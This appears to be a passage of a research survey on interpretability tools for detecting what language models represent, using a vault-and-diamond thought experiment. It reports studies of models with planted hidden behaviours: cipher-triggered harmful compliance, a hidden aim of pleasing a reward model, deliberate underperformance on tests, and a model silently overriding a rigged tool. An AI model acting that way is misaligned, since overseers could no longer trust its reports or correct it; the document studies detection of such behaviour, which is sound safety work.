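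For some questions, a measurement exists but comes too late or does too much harm. Carrying out a plan would show whether it causes a disaster, but only after the disaster had happened. For other questions, there is no obvious way to measure the answer, such as whether people would approve of an outcome if they fully understood it.

Investigators can check for some hidden objectives by observing behaviour, but not others. An auditor who suspects that a model recommends bottled water too often can ask it for advice and count how often it does so. She can't use this method to test a suspicion that the model would act differently in a situation she can't stage. Anthropic raises the related question of how to know whether its audits of real models caught everything. In an auditing game, the people who planted the behaviour know what there was to find, but no one has this knowledge about a model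 whose objectives arose in ordinary training.

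## Naming a dictionary unit by its effects instead of its examples

Labels based on examples can't distinguish a unit that tracks truth from one that tracks belief, so Marks suggests functional interpretation, which means understanding a unit by its role in the model's circuits. That role consists of which earlier units affect it and which later units it affects. He calls this his best guess for a way forward, but leaves open whether even a full catalogue of the circuits a unit belongs to would help.

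### Tracing what feeds a unit and what reads it

Marks and colleagues developed a way to find such circuits in the same work as SHIFT. The investigator chooses a number $m$ that depends on the model's output, runs the model on an input $x$, and forces unit $u$ to the value $u'$ that it takes on a different input. The change in $m$ is the unit's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(u = u')\big) - m(x)$$

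The researchers tested this on subject-verb agreement. A model should give "has" a higher probability than "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees", and the reverse after "The girls that the teacher sees". They set $m$ to the difference between the two verbs' log probabilities and estimated the effect on $m$ of every unit and of the links between units. Some units detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect where the clause ends, which helps the model carry the information about the subject to the units that favour one verb form.

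About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on such sentences. Some of these nodes were reconstruction errors, so a circuit can include parts of the activations that the dictionary failed to capture. Removing the errors from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used similar tracing on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Units for "ends in 91" were active while it read the problem, and a unit for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends in 91" units had more influence. The units' sources distinguish the model's own calculation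 from a result it was shown, which is close to the distinction an investigator needs in the vault.

### An intervention with two possible outcomes

Suppose that, besides the footage, the vault's predictor forecasts the readings of a scale under the diamond, which go into a log that nobody opens, and what a guard watching the footage will say over the radio. A unit for the diamond's presence should take input from units that track the thief, and it should feed the forecast of the log. A unit for the guard's belief should take input from units that track what the camera records, and it should feed the forecast of her words.

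The investigator can test this by changing one unit at a time. She needs a scene where a screen already blocks the guard's view, because without the screen, removing the diamond would also change the footage and therefore what the guard says, so the truth unit would affect both forecasts. In one such scene, the diamond is gone and the screen shows a picture of it.

| Change to the predictor | Forecast of the scale log | Forecast of the guard's words |
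|---|---|---|
| Set the truth unit to "present" | Changes from empty to the diamond's weight | Stays at "safe" |
| Set the belief unit to "she thinks it is gone" | Stays at empty | Changes from "safe" to "stolen" |

Nobody has to say where the diamond is, because the result depends on which forecast changes. This is a real advantage over labelled scenes.

The test can still mislead someone about when a unit fires. In the earlier dictionary with a merged unit, setting the "deceived" unit to zero in the tampered scene changes the guard's forecast words but not the log. Its effects therefore suggest the name "the guard thinks the diamond is there", although it fires only when she is deceived.

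*From Input to Output* (2026) proposes describing each unit in three ways: what activates it, what it makes the model produce, and how the two are connected. In the paper's example, a unit activates on "cat" and "kitten" and makes the model more likely to produce "cute" and "lovely". These descriptions would at least show that the "deceived" unit is inactive in most scenes where the guard says "safe". The investigator could see this without knowing which scenes involve tampering, though she might still attribute the inactivity to feature absorption.

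### When the two outcomes coincide

The test requires a forecast that depends on the truth and not on what anyone thinks. A model that only predicts human writing may make few such forecasts. A theft that nobody notices today can still affect its predictions if a newspaper reports it next week. If nobody ever discovers the theft, no text depends on it, and training gives the model little incentive to represent it.

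The test also fails if both units affect the same outputs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Li and others that shifting activations along a truth direction makes language models more truthful. This is evidence that the direction affects what they write. But a direction for "what informed people think" would also improve their answers to questions that people can answer.

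A similar difficulty arises in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), where "belief" means the model's own probabilities for the hidden process behind a text. Changing these probabilities usually changes the next-word prediction too, so an effect could come from the changed prediction alone. The researchers therefore also changed the probabilities in a direction that leaves the next-word prediction the same, and report a distinctive effect on the model's representations. If two units affect the predictor's immediate forecasts in the same way, an investigator could likewise look for differences in their effects inside the predictor. She would then have to interpret the later representations, so some of the naming problem would remain.

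Even the scale isn't a perfect guide, because a unit that tracks only the weight on it would also pass as a truth unit.

### Whether researchers can change one concept at a time

The vault test assumes that changing one unit does not affect the other concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues checked this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using about 383,000 generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most units responded to only one concept, though each concept was spread over many units.

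For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they chose the unit with the most estimated influence on it and raised that unit to five times its highest activation in training. Probes on the last layer measured the change $\Delta$ in the log probability of every value. The unit's selectivity is

$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{intended}}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

where the sum covers all values of the other three concepts. TopK dictionaries for Gemma averaged 0.25 when the concepts were nearly independent in the training data. At that score, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended one. The best unit scored 1.21.

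Side effects of this size would make the vault test less clear but not necessarily useless, because the investigator could still see which forecast changes more. Mueller and colleagues also found that when they raised two units together, the effects added up almost exactly. Suppose raising the truth unit by one step shifts the log's forecast by 1 and the guard's by 0.5, while raising the belief unit by one step shifts the log's by 0.5 and the guard's by 1. If effects also add when a unit is lowered, raising the truth unit by one step and lowering the belief unit by half a step would shift the log's forecast by 0.75 and leave the guard's unchanged.

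The experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, so its scores may not apply to truth and belief. It also found that most methods, including labelled probes, got worse at finding a concept when its correlation with another rose above 0.5. This is worrying for the vault, because truth and belief would probably be much more strongly correlated than that.

Separate changes do seem possible in some models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, that predicts the behaviour of interacting agents and represents each agent's belief in a separate part of the activations. The researchers replaced one agent's belief at a time and compared the model's new predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for the altered beliefs. They report that each agent's belief can be changed separately in this way. They could calculate the right prediction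 because they knew the rules of the system, whereas the vault investigator would have only a rough expectation.

### Interventions that fail or change direction

An intervention can also fail to have its intended effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of activations during an agent's reasoning predicted fairly well how settled it was on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But shifting those activations towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as shifting them in a random direction. The study warns against concluding that the representation has no causal role. Similarly, a vault unit could still represent the truth even if intervening on it changes neither forecast.

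Belinkov distinguishes between information that a probe can recover and information that the model uses. *VASAE* (2026) adds a third possibility, that changing a unit controls behaviour. The vault test is mostly about whether the model uses the information.

Some failures come from how researchers intervene. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses a toy task in which a model estimates the mean and spread of some numbers. The model's activations for different estimates lie on a curved surface. Moving the activations in a straight line can cause unintended changes that following the surface avoids. So some side effects may be weak evidence about whether a model represents two concepts separately.

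Effects also depend on context, which is a harder problem. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the same steering intervention shifted a model's answers to questions about chakras one way in an empty prompt and the opposite way in a long conversation. A unit could therefore pass the vault test with a staged screen and have a different effect in a robbery nobody has thought of.

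*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also studies a unit's role, but from the model's weights, without intervening. Among other things, it checks whether a unit changes which earlier words a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to that position. A unit like this might never match a recognisable word. The method could plausibly help interpret the switches that Steele and colleagues found between a character's belief and reality, since those switches select a colour without representing one.

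### Activation oracles

Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations in plain English. Such a model is a reporter in ARC's sense, so the answers it is trained on matter as much as a viewer's labels did.

The training set for *Activation Oracles* has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle must predict the text before or after the activations it receives. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, including some about whether a statement is true. The other 64,000 are about instructions a model has been given. People know the answers to the true-or-false questions, so an oracle that reports informed human opinion again fits them as well as one that reports what the model represents.

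Training an oracle to predict the surrounding text requires no human judgement about truth, but it doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator, and it may even favour the simulator. An oracle can use activations to reconstruct what the model read and then answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. For a scene in the vault, the oracle would recover the footage and judge it as a viewer would, as the human simulator does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that text inversion makes these oracles hard to evaluate.

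One test rules it out as the whole explanation. The researchers trained models on invented biographies, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. These facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have got some of them from the activations. But nobody in the test held a false belief about the biographies, so the test can't distinguish a translator from a simulator. The oracles also often gave wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty.

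### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method has no question and no correct answer. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. This resembles a sparse autoencoder with sentences in place of units.

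Suppose that, in the vault, normal scenes again have activation $a + c$ and tampered ones $c$, and that 1% of scenes are tampered. A verbalizer that always wrote "the diamond is there" would leave an average error of at least 0.0099, because the reconstructor would receive the same text for both kinds of scene. A verbalizer that distinguished them could have zero error. So this loss penalises a pure human simulator, but only slightly, and only if the training data include tampered scenes.

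Unfortunately, the loss is the same for any wording that distinguishes them. The verbalizer could write "the diamond is there, and it is Tuesday" for tampered scenes, and the reconstructor could learn to turn this into $c$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

The words get their ordinary meanings from an earlier stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and describes what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. Both models first train on these descriptions, and a penalty later discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far. Humans write none of the descriptions, but they still come from a reader who sees only the text. The equivalent reader of a tampered scene would see a diamond. The reconstruction loss plays the same role for the activations as an encoder's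 loss, but the first stage supplies much of the naming map, so the tie between direct translators and human simulators can return there.

Rewording the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so they aren't simply a private code. But they contain many false claims about the text the model has read, and further training didn't make these less frequent. Claims about a general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details.

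The explanations also make it convenient to intervene on a model's activations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a rule that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number when a user then asked for an odd one. The researchers edited explanations of its activations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They converted the original and edited texts into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

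This is decent evidence that the explanation described something the model was using, because the edit changed the supposed reason without mentioning odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. An investigator could make a similar edit in the vault, changing "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", and check whether the log and the guard's words change.

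### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe their own behaviour. They made 682 versions of one language model, each with a known planted behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each version state its behaviour when asked. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes targets of the same kind, such as "I became more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion."

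The people who plant a behaviour know what it is, just as an operator who stages a robbery knows how to label it. But careful testing could reveal these behaviours too, so an adapter that reports what a patient investigator would conclude fits the targets just as well as one that reports what the model represents. The targets again don't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator, although the simulated human is now better informed.

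Besides the AuditBench models, where it beat earlier tools, the adapter faced three kinds of model unlike those in its training:

- Nine models answered harmful requests only when the request was in a cipher. With 100 reports from each to summarise, another language model identified the lost refusals at least once for seven of them. The reports never mentioned the cipher.
- One model had 52 habits that all served a hidden aim of scoring well with a reward model. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits and never stated the aim. It had practised only on models with one planted behaviour each, which may be why.
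- Two models deliberately did badly on tests. The adapter reported behaviour of this kind in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that didn't do it, and it failed to say when it happened.

False reports are a serious weakness. On models without any planted behaviour, the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can report something that was already in the model when the adapter was trained. For two behaviours, the rates of correct reports were 8% and 10% in this case, compared with 22% and 26% when they added the behaviour after training the adapter. Without the adapter, the rate was zero. The lower figures are more relevant to the vault, because the predictor would have learned about tampering in its original training.
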